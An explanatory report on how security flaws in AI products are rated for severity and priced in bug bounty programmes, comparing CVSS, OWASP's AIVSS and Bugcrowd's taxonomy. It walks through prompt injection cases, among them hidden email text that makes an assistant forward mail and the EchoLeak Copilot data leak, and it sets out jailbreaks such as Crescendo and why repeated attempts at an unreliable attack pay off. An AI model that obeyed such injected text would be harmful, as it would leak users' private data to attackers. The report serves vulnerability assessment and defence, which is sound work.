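# How AI vulnerabilities are rated for severity and priced in bug bounty programmes

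## What counts as an AI vulnerability, and how do severity ratings and bounties work?

A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws under stated rules. The rules name the products that researchers may test (the scope), the kinds of flaw that qualify and, usually, the rewards. Some organisations instead run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports and gives researchers some legal protection but pays nothing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bounty programme and 16% an unpaid one, while 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their rules. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product therefore often has to work out whether it qualifies from rules written only for ordinary software.

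### From report to reward

Suppose a company sells an email assistant, a language model with access to the customer's mailbox that summarises messages, drafts replies and sends them on request. A researcher with a test account notices that the web address of each summary ends in a mailbox number. Changing the number brings up a summary of a stranger's mail.

The next steps vary between companies, but Microsoft has published its procedure in enough detail to serve as an example. The researcher writes down the steps that reproduce the problem and submits them through a web portal. Under the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Microsoft follows, the researcher also keeps the finding private while the company works on a fix. Staff first triage the report by checking whether it describes a security vulnerability, typically within two working days. If it does, Microsoft then assigns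 it a case number and a case manager.

Staff then try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity, meaning how bad its technical consequences could be. This takes a few days to two weeks. Microsoft uses four levels (critical, important, moderate and low) and sends only critical and important cases to its engineers for a fix. It normally closes the others, which the portal then shows as "Complete". Microsoft warns that this status does not mean the flaw is fixed.

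After the assessment, a separate bounty team decides whether to pay for the report. Developing the fix usually takes the longest. When the fix reaches customers, the researcher gets public credit and may talk about the finding.

Microsoft could apparently pay a researcher for a flaw and then leave it in the product. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, offers rewards for flaws rated moderate, but under the general procedure Microsoft would close a moderate case without a fix.

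### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that converts answers to questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. It grew out of a research project that a US government advisory council commissioned in 2003. Security companies then used incompatible and often proprietary scores, according to Gomstyn and Jonker's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams around the world, now owns and maintains the standard. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023.

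The core of the system is the base score, which covers the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across customers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out five questions about how an attacker exploits the flaw and three about the damage, one each for loss of confidentiality (people see information they should not), integrity (someone alters data without permission) and availability (the system slows down or stops). An analyst might answer them as follows for the mailbox-number flaw.

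| Question | Possible answers | Mailbox-number flaw |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker reach the system? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical | Network |
| Must the attacker get round a built-in defence? | Low or high complexity | Low |
| Does the attack need particular conditions in the running system? | None, present | None |
| What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high | None, if anyone can open an account |
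| Must another person do something? | None, passive, active | None |
| How much confidentiality goes? | High, low, none | High |
| How much integrity goes? | High, low, none | None |
| How much availability goes? | High, low, none | None |

The analyst answers the three damage questions twice, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other system the attack affects. The score then comes from a lookup table that FIRST built from experts' comparisons of different sets of answers. A score of 0.0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical.

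The security profession also uses the three kinds of damage to decide what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of disclosed flaws, each with its own identifier, and under its definition a flaw that causes none of the three should have no entry. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government database that adds scores to the catalogue, applies the same rule. Much of the difficulty in applying this definition to AI arises because a model can produce something dreadful without causing any of the three.

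### Severity, risk and price

A bounty table attaches a sum of money to each severity band. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for other organisations, recommends two sets of minimum rewards in its guide *AI Bug Bounty*. The lower set is for AI products with some safeguards in place, and the higher set is for products that are hard to set up or that researchers have already tested heavily. The guide defines the bands by example rather than by CVSS score. For instance, taking over another user's account through the assistant is rated critical, while getting the assistant to reveal sensitive information about oneself is rated low. The CVSS score ranges below come from FIRST and are shown beside the sums for comparison.

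| Band | CVSS score | HackerOne's usual minimum | HackerOne's minimum for well-tested or complex products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | $200 | $500 |

The severity scores in a table like this don't reliably measure danger, and a larger bounty doesn't necessarily mean a higher score.

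According to NVD's guidance, CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Risk depends on how likely an attack is and on what a particular organisation stands to lose. The base score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit, but not whether anyone is trying to exploit it. FIRST provides further questions about known attacks and the customer's own systems, but leaves the customer to answer them, and NVD publishes only base scores. FIRST also excludes matters such as the number of customers affected, the money lost in a breach and the harm to a company's reputation. Missing information can widen the gap between severity and risk, because NVD's staff assume the worst and score a flaw 10.0 if the vendor announces it without details.

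Each programme sets its own bounties, and flaws with the same severity rating can earn different amounts. On the version of its Copilot bounty page dated April 2026, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code, but up to $8,000 for a critical cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The bounty also depends on the quality of the report. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (the MSRC is the company's security response centre) defines three grades of report, because vague reports take longer to assess. A low-quality report of the same critical flaw that lets an attacker run code would earn $10,000.

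These are list prices. The amounts researchers actually receive differ and are much harder to find. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports one of the few totals, which covers Microsoft's programmes for software of every kind: just over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026. The average was roughly $7,900 a report, and the largest single reward was $200,000.

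### Four meanings of "AI bug"

The mailbox-number flaw is a classic software flaw that happens to be in an AI product. The web service around the language model fails to check who is asking, and the model itself plays no part. An online photo album could have the same fault. Reports of this kind fit existing rating and bounty systems well. Piao and colleagues found that vendors accepted breaches of an AI system's basic security, such as reading another customer's data, in 91% of the cases where their rules mentioned them.

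An AI-specific flaw works through the model's own behaviour and has a security effect. For example, an attacker might email the customer a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. When the customer asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant also reads the invisible line and forwards the messages. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text as instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads, as here, and direct when the attacker types it in. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives an example of the direct kind, in which a user tells a translation app to ignore its directions and produce a taunt.

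The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers should think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Here, the attacker isn't allowed to forward mail but the email assistant is, so the attacker uses the white text to make the assistant forward it.

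Whether such flaws need their own rules is disputed. Piao and colleagues set out the argument against separate rules, which is that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model, so the mechanism hardly matters. The argument for separate rules is that these attacks exploit patterns a model has learned from data, which nobody wrote as code and which traditional accounts of attackers leave out. In practice, severity ratings tend to depend on outcomes. Microsoft, for example, rates prompt injection by its security impact in its bug bar, a published table of severity levels for each type of flaw. By the same logic, a customer who tricks the assistant into revealing only the customer's own mail has carried out a prompt injection but has not found an AI-specific flaw.

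A content issue is harmful, false or offensive output that involves no breach of a system or of another user's data. For example, the customer might persuade the assistant to draft a hateful letter to a neighbour, which its safeguards should have prevented. Input that bypasses safeguards in this way is a jailbreak, and a jailbreak is universal when one method works across many requests. Some content issues need no jailbreak, such as when the assistant invents a meeting and includes it in a summary.

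*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bounty platform Intigriti, distinguishes AI failures that CVSS can score from those it can't. CVSS applies when a chatbot reveals another customer's order details, because that breaches confidentiality. When a model produces hateful language on demand, there is no technical breach to score. The harm depends on who sees the language, so a slur in marketing copy for a children's book is much worse for the company than the same slur on an internal page. Red Hat, a software company that supplies AI models, does not classify harmful content as a security vulnerability.

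Sources have not always distinguished jailbreaks from prompt injection. An older version of the *LLM01* entry from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, whereas IBM treats them as different techniques. The choice of term can decide whether a report is eligible. Among the vendor policies that Piao and colleagues studied, prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where it came up, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11, though these numbers are small.

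Last, an AI-found bug is a flaw in any software that someone discovered or reported with the help of AI. For example, a researcher sets a coding agent to work on the part of the email assistant that opens attachments, and the agent finds an error that lets a specially made file run code on the company's server. The flaw is a classic one. A single report can have two labels because "AI-found" describes how the flaw was found, while the other three labels describe what is wrong. Such reports are now numerous enough to affect budgets. According to eSecurity Planet, AI caused a dramatic rise in the number of reports Microsoft received in the first half of 2026.

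Of the 33 programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities, Piao and colleagues found that nine paid more for them than for most traditional flaws of comparable severity, 20 paid the same and four paid less. The count combines breaches of AI systems, attacks on models and harmful output, so whether AI flaws pay more, as people often say, depends on which kind is meant.

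## Why do AI flaws fit standard severity scales badly?

CVSS works adequately for the mailbox-number flaw and other classic flaws in AI products, but AI-specific flaws and content issues are harder to score. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed an AI-specific flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, and scored it 9.3 (critical). NVD scored the same flaw 7.5 (high), and both scores are defensible.

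### The two scores for EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and nicknamed EchoLeak. It is an indirect prompt injection. According to a post reproduced on Intruder's tracking page for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711*, the attack starts with a malicious email that sits unread in an employee's inbox. When the employee asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot's document search adds the email to the material the model reads. The model then treats the email's text as instructions and leaks internal data. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint (Microsoft's document store for organisations) among the data that could leak, and reports no evidence of real attacks.

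Both raters used CVSS 3.1, the version before the current one, 4.0. It has eight questions and uses a formula instead of 4.0's lookup table. Seven of the questions resemble those in 4.0. The eighth, Scope, is whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, gives Microsoft's answers, and Intruder's page gives NVD's. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights.

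| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low, 0.22 | None, 0 |
| Availability (A) | None, 0 | None, 0 |

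Analysts write these answers as a string of abbreviations, such as AV:N for a network attack vector. Microsoft's string differs from NVD's in only two values. Microsoft rated the scope as changed (S:C) and the integrity impact as low (I:L), while NVD rated the scope as unchanged (S:U) and the integrity impact as none (I:N).

The calculation follows NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four answers give an exploitability figure, which is the same for both raters:

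8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three damage answers combine as 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). With NVD's answers this comes to 0.56. When Scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the result by 6.42, adds exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

With Microsoft's answers the combined damage is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568. A changed Scope brings in a different impact formula and a further multiplier of 1.08:

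7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which rounds up to 9.3

Neither disagreement alone would have made the flaw critical. NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had accepted only the changed Scope, and 8.2 if it had accepted only the small loss of integrity. In a programme that applied HackerOne's usual minimum rewards to CVSS bands, the two together would raise the reward from $2,000 for a high flaw to $5,000 for a critical one.

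Both raters answered that the attack requires no action from another person, although it only works once an employee asks Copilot a question. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the official CVSS examples count merely visiting a page where an attacker has stored a script as an action by the victim. If the employee's question also counts, NVD's score drops from 7.5 to 6.5, which is medium severity.

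### Which component is at fault

NVD gave its reasons in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), an audit of Microsoft's ratings. Its analysts identified no integrity impact. They found it unclear whether Scope had changed, and added: "No identification of security boundaries being crossed."

To rate Scope, a rater first has to decide which component is flawed, and EchoLeak has several candidates. The model treated an outsider's text as instructions. The document search placed that text beside confidential files. Some other part of Copilot let the data leave the company. If the model is the flawed component, the documents lie outside it and Scope has changed. If the flawed component is Copilot as a whole, it already had permission to read the documents, and the attack arguably crossed no boundary. The one-sentence public description of the flaw doesn't make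 clear which component is at fault.

Microsoft also reclassified the weakness behind EchoLeak. OpenCVE's history shows that Microsoft first filed it under CWE-77, the entry for command injection in a standard list of software weaknesses. The record now lists CWE-74, a broader entry for injection in general.

CVSS 4.0 removes the Scope question. NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* lists the eleven questions in the newer base score, with separate ones for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. This is an improvement because a rater can record the lost documents directly instead of declaring a change of Scope that alters the whole formula. However, the rater must still decide whether the documents belong to the vulnerable system or to another one, which is much the same problem. Version 4.0 also offers "passive" as an answer on user interaction, which seems to suit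 an employee who only asks an ordinary question.

### Impact depends on what the model can reach

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines the base score using the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments where the software runs. This is tolerable for a mail server, because every copy handles mail. It suits a language model less well, because the same model may power a toy chatbot or have free access to a company's mailboxes.

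The table shows how much the score for the earlier example, white text hidden in an email to a customer, can change across three versions of the email assistant. The other answers are the ones NVD gave for EchoLeak.

| What the assistant can do | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary, which the attacker can distort | None | Low | None | 5.3 (medium) |
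| Search the mailbox and open outside web links, which can carry data away | High | None | None | 7.5 (high) |
| Also send, alter and delete messages | High | High | High | 9.8 (critical) |

The hidden text and the model are the same in all three cases. A developer who supplies only the model can't tell which row applies, and assuming the worst would push the score for nearly every successful injection towards the one in the last row. The company that builds the assistant is better placed to tell, but its score goes out of date when it connects the assistant to a payment system.

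The severity of a flaw can also vary between customers of the same product. Barlow imagines a bank and an entertainment app with the same flaw and the same CVSS score, and argues that the real severity would be completely different for each. CVSS lets customers adjust the score, but Barlow thinks the adjustments still leave out matters such as regulatory trouble. Much of this applies to classic flaws too, but severity varies more with an AI assistant because the same mechanism can lead to almost any outcome that the connected tools allow.

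### An attack that works one time in twenty

Anyone who changes the mailbox number sees a stranger's mail every time. Prompt injection is less reliable because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from likely options, so the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Low reliability protects a system less than it might seem to. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5% of the time, 100 tries give:

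1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

If each email has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 99.4% chance of getting through at least once, and 14 are enough for a better than even chance. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. Staff who check the report by repeating the researcher's steps five times have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing the attack fail every time, and might well close a report of a real flaw. They can make a much better decision if the researcher measures the success rate over many runs and reports it.

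The 99.4% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but a filter that catches one copy of the email may catch all of them, and a company might block the sender after the tenth odd message. If the victim notices when an attempt fails, the attacker may get only one try. The figure is best read as applying when nobody is watching for the attack.

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be rated low or high. In the Microsoft audit, NVD's analysts rejected several "high" ratings because they could find no race condition, no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. A race condition is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only if two operations happen to run in a particular order, so CVSS already makes some allowance for chance. A rater could treat an unreliable injection the same way, which would lower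 NVD's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 5.9. But the score would drop by the same amount whether the attack worked 60% of the time or 5%. CVSS 4.0 moves special conditions of this kind into a separate metric, which also has only two possible values.

Some programmes instead set a minimum success rate for eligibility. OpenAI, for example, requires certain attacks to work at least half the time, so the 5% attack would not qualify.

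### Harm that scores zero

CVSS 3.1 gives a flaw a score of exactly 0.0 if it causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy the attack is. In the Crescendo jailbreak, for example, the user begins with harmless requests and escalates over the conversation. Nobody's data leaks and the service keeps running, so the score is zero whether the model writes a rude poem or instructions for making a poison.

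A rater could argue that the jailbreak damages integrity, because the model no longer behaves as its developer intended. That would raise the score to 5.3, but the limerick and the poison would still get the same score.

Raters do stretch their answers like this when they dislike the resulting score. Wunder and colleagues asked CVSS users to score two minor security shortcomings that an attacker can't directly exploit, such as a server that announces its software version. Some participants gave them zero. Others thought zero was wrong, and one admitted arbitrarily picking "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score.

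As Barlow explains, the Safety question in CVSS 4.0 covers predictable injury to people when someone exploits a technical vulnerability, such as a flaw in a medical device. It doesn't cover a model that gives dangerous answers. It is also a supplemental question, and according to FIRST, those don't change the final score.

### There may be no patch

Developers normally fix a classic flaw by changing code, and users can then tell from the version number whether their copy is safe. For prompt injection, developers can retrain the model, filter its input or remove some of its tools, but these measures often make an attack less likely to work without removing the weakness. Suppose a new filter cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the CVSS base score does not change.

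When a second researcher gets past the filter with different wording, the bounty programme's staff must decide whether that is a new flaw or the old one. Programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the second researcher's reward depends on this decision.

EchoLeak's record shows how poorly the catalogue suits a flaw with no patch to install. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before disclosure, and customers didn't need to do anything. Yet OpenCVE still displays "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", and the product entry lists a wildcard instead of an affected version. This mismatch arises because Microsoft runs Copilot as an online service, and a classic flaw in a hosted service could leave the same kind of record.

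### The study of 56 attacks

The difficulties described so far are supported by argument and one disputed flaw. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how existing scoring systems perform on 56 attacks on language models. The attacks were of seven types, with eight of each, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, theft of a model by querying it, and poisoning of its training data.

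Each attack was scored with four systems: CVSS; DREAD, an older scheme whose five factors include reproducibility; the OWASP Risk Rating, which combines likelihood with impact; and SSVC, which sorts flaws with a decision tree instead of a numerical score.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, each rated every factor for every attack. The researchers averaged the three ratings, rounded the result and then reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They said they used models because human experts might have needed months or years to do the scoring.

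Mansour Bahar and Wazan reasoned that a useful factor should distinguish one attack from another. For DREAD and the OWASP system, whose factors are numbers, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer and highest when the answers spread evenly over the options. They found little variation across the attacks. Factors with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS, distinguished the attacks least, and more general factors did better. They concluded that language models need their own scoring systems.

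The finding fits the arguments above, but the method may have produced some of the sameness. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested language models on more than 31,000 catalogued flaws, giving them only the written descriptions. GPT-4o, one of the three raters in the 56-attack study, rated required privileges correctly 65% of the time. It rated attack complexity correctly 82% of the time, slightly less than the 84% it would have scored by always answering "low". The models leaned towards the most common answers, which will make different attacks look alike. Averaging several models' ratings does little to correct this, because the models tended to get the same flaws wrong and combining their answers helped only marginally.

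Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method against nine ordinary flaws that already had ratings. The models' CVSS answers matched completely for seven of the nine, but their SSVC answers matched for only one. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the official ratings may have been in the models' training data.

The attacks were also mostly techniques from research papers, not tied to a particular product, tools or data. Impact depends heavily on those, so the scores could be expected to cluster. The study had no matching set of 56 classic flaws for comparison, and classic flaws cluster too. In the data that Jafarikhah and colleagues used, 84% had low attack complexity and 73% could be attacked over a network. The study is therefore weak evidence that CVSS separates AI attacks any worse than it separates classic flaws.

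### Raters disagree about classic flaws too

EchoLeak gives some support to Barlow's view that CVSS still works for an AI flaw with an ordinary security effect. Microsoft and NVD gave it the same rating on six of the eight CVSS metrics. Most importantly, both found that an outsider could obtain highly confidential data.

Their disagreement over Scope was also routine. The audit covered 40 Microsoft flaws, and NVD's analysts gave the same reason for rejecting a changed Scope in 11 of the other 39. Across all 40 flaws, the two sides agreed on 263 of 320 answers, or 82%, but they agreed on all eight answers for only eight flaws. The bounty platform HackerOne had a similar agreement rate of 79.5%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026).

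*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared severity ratings for 43,997 flaws that both NVD and the organisation responsible for the catalogue entry had scored. The ratings conflicted for 26,931 flaws (61%). The causes raters gave included thin public descriptions and facts that only the vendor knew, both of which probably applied to EchoLeak.

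One example is a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers. NVD, Red Hat and Canonical all said an attacker needs no prior privileges, but two analysts who had carried out the attack said it takes high privileges, because the attacker must already have full control inside the container.

Zhang and colleagues also found that bounty platforms and NVD were especially likely to differ over the amount of damage. They suggest that researchers may stress certain impacts to qualify for a reward. That is plausible, though they didn't test it.

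Individual raters are inconsistent as well. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users score familiar kinds of flaw, and the users split roughly 60 to 40 on the Scope metric every time. Nine months later, 59 of them each scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings changed level. People with more years of CVSS experience scored no better. Most participants still found the system useful.

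A gap between two raters is normal, so EchoLeak is weaker evidence that AI flaws are special. The other difficulties remain, because even two raters in perfect agreement would have nowhere to record a 5% success rate and would both give the jailbreak a zero.

### NVD gives fewer second opinions

Disagreements like the one over EchoLeak will now often go unseen. NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, used to analyse every flaw in the catalogue and add its own severity score, even when the submitter had already supplied one. It ended both practices on 15 April 2026. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and its staff couldn't clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024, although they processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025.

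NIST still lists every flaw, but it now adds details such as scores and affected products only to priority entries. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), an entry has priority if attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, if the US federal government uses the software, or if the software is "critical" under a presidential order. The definition of critical software covers operating systems, web browsers, backup tools and several other categories, none of which is AI.

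An AI product can still qualify if federal agencies use it or if it is a component that a web browser needs in order to work. A small open-source framework for building AI agents could easily meet none of the three criteria. If its maintainers submit a flaw without a score, the entry may stay unscored.

For priority entries, the more important change is that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has provided one. If Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak today, the database would probably show only Microsoft's 9.3, without NIST's 7.5. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws. Anyone can email to request an analysis or a separate score, and NIST handles requests for analysis as resources allow.

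Zhang and colleagues report that before January 2025, 48% of the submitting organisations typically differed from NVD on at least one answer per flaw, and afterwards only 16% did. But that comparison counts a flaw as agreed when NVD gives no score of its own, so agreement will look better the fewer second scores NIST produces.

Bounty payments don't directly depend on any of this, because a programme normally rates a report itself before the public entry appears. But a researcher who thinks the company has rated an AI flaw too low will less often have an independent government score to cite in an appeal.

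## What severity scales have been made for AI, and do they work better?

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP computes a score for flaws in AI agents, which are models that plan and act through other software. Bugcrowd (2025), a bounty platform, assigns default priorities to types of AI flaw. Microsoft and HackerOne rate AI flaws by what an attacker can achieve with them. All three approaches handle some AI flaws better than CVSS alone, but there is very little evidence that any of them gives consistent or accurate ratings. The only evidence in OWASP's specification for AIVSS, the most detailed of the three, is a survey of the specification's own contributors.

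### How AIVSS builds on CVSS

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. AIVSS is based on the premise that a flaw does more damage in a system that can act by itself. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw that CVSS scores at 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what the data means and email it to a competitor.

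An assessor first rates the flaw with CVSS 4.0. OWASP doesn't allow 3.1 scores as a starting point, so neither of the published EchoLeak scores would do. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1.0 on each of ten factors, and the total determines how far the score moves from the CVSS figure towards 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

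The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) if defences are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity band using the same boundaries as CVSS.

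### Scoring a flaw in a purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to read typed requests from staff and order what they need. An employee adds a note to a request telling the agent to send a colleague's next order to a different address, and the agent does so. This flaw is specific to AI because the model wrongly treats the note as an instruction and changes another user's data.

Under CVSS 4.0, the employee attacks over the network with an ordinary account, needs no special conditions or help from anyone else, and causes a small loss of integrity. The score is 5.3 (medium). The table gives the agent's marks on the ten factors, with short versions of OWASP's criteria for the lowest and highest marks.

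| Factor | Criterion for 0 | Criterion for 1.0 | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1.0 (orders without sign-off) |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 (approved suppliers only) |
| Language | Structured input only | Free text directly drives actions | 1.0 (acts on typed requests) |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive decisions | 0.5 (checks stock levels) |
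| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | High variance, weak safeguards | 0.5 (varies within strict limits) |
| Opacity | Full record of decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 (patchy logs) |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 (remembers one session) |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 (one account) |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 (works alone) |
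| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 (fixed set-up) |

The factors add up to 4.5. With the default threat multiplier and no mitigation:

(10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.052

5.3 + 2.052 = 7.352, which rounds to 7.4 (high)

Now suppose a manager has to confirm every order. Autonomy falls from 1.0 to 0, and the sum from 4.5 to 3.5:

(10 − 5.3) × 0.35 × 0.97 = 1.596

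5.3 + 1.596 = 6.896, which rounds to 6.9 (medium)

The score drops by only half a point, although a manager who looks at the address would probably stop most of these attacks. Every factor has the same weight, so if the company also connected the agent to a large network of other agents, the score would go back up to 7.4.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. If the company had partial defences instead of a manager's check, the score would be 6.1. With strong defences it would be 4.9, which is below the original CVSS score of 5.3 even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. The factor multiplies the whole score, so no flaw can score above 8.3 with partial defences or above 6.7 with strong ones. A flaw can therefore be rated critical only if the assessor judges the defences absent or ineffective.

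### What the extra factors add

AIVSS does improve on the CVSS base score in one respect. It gives a company credit for making an agent safer when nobody can fix the underlying flaw. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant off its goal over many conversations. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. For cases like this, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory ahead of patching. Limiting the assistant's memory to a single session would lower the AIVSS score to 6.7.

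The formula is less useful for ranking flaws within one product. If the factors stay the same, AIVSS ranks flaws in the same order as CVSS but moves their scores closer together. In the purchasing agent, flaws with CVSS scores of 3.0 and 8.0 get AIVSS scores of 6.1 and 8.9. The order changes only if the assessor varies the factors or the multipliers from flaw to flaw. OWASP's own examples vary the factors by leaving out abilities that play no part in the attack.

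AIVSS also doesn't solve the problem of harm that scores zero. If a user jailbreaks the purchasing agent, the CVSS score is 0.0, but the formula still adds an uplift:

(10 − 0) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 4.365, which rounds to 4.4 (medium)

The agent gets 4.4 whether it writes a limerick or instructions for making a poison, because the whole score comes from the agent's abilities rather than the harm.

AIVSS also does not record how often an attack works. Its non-determinism factor covers how much the agent's behaviour varies, so an injection that succeeds 5% of the time gets the same mark as one that succeeds 60% of the time. A less predictable agent gets a higher score, even if this makes a particular attack fail more often.

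The score may count some of an agent's abilities twice. When assessors rate damage to other systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach.

All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated high or critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. High ratings are expected because the examples describe serious risks, but the uplift would also raise the ratings of many minor flaws. With the default multipliers, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 is rated medium in any agent whose factors add up to 2.5 or more.

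### A default priority for each type of flaw

Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT) is a list of flaw types, most of which have a default priority from P1 (the most severe) to P5. It involves no arithmetic. Bugcrowd added the first entries for language models in December 2023 and presented them as a way to standardise how researchers report such flaws and how the platform prioritises them (Bugcrowd, 2023). The table shows the AI entries in version 1.15, dated March 2025, beside classic flaws with the same default priority. It combines the published list with the change log in Bugcrowd's *vulnerability rating taxonomy*.

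| Default priority | AI entries | Examples of classic flaws |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Prompt injection; language model output handling; training data poisoning | Remote code execution; SQL injection |
| P2 | Excessive agency or permission manipulation | Stored cross-site scripting by an ordinary user against anyone |
| P3 | None | Viewing sensitive information by changing a guessable number |
| Varies | Prompt injection that uses up computing resources; eight kinds of bias | Leaks of personal information |

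"Output handling" covers products that pass a model's output to other software without proper checks, and "excessive agency" covers models with more power to act than they should have. No AI entry has a default of P4 or P5. The bias entries date from July 2024 and, according to Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.14)*, are meant to reduce social harm from AI bias and discrimination. Biased output is usually a content issue, so the taxonomy gives researchers a way to report some harms that CVSS scores at zero, but it doesn't rate their severity.

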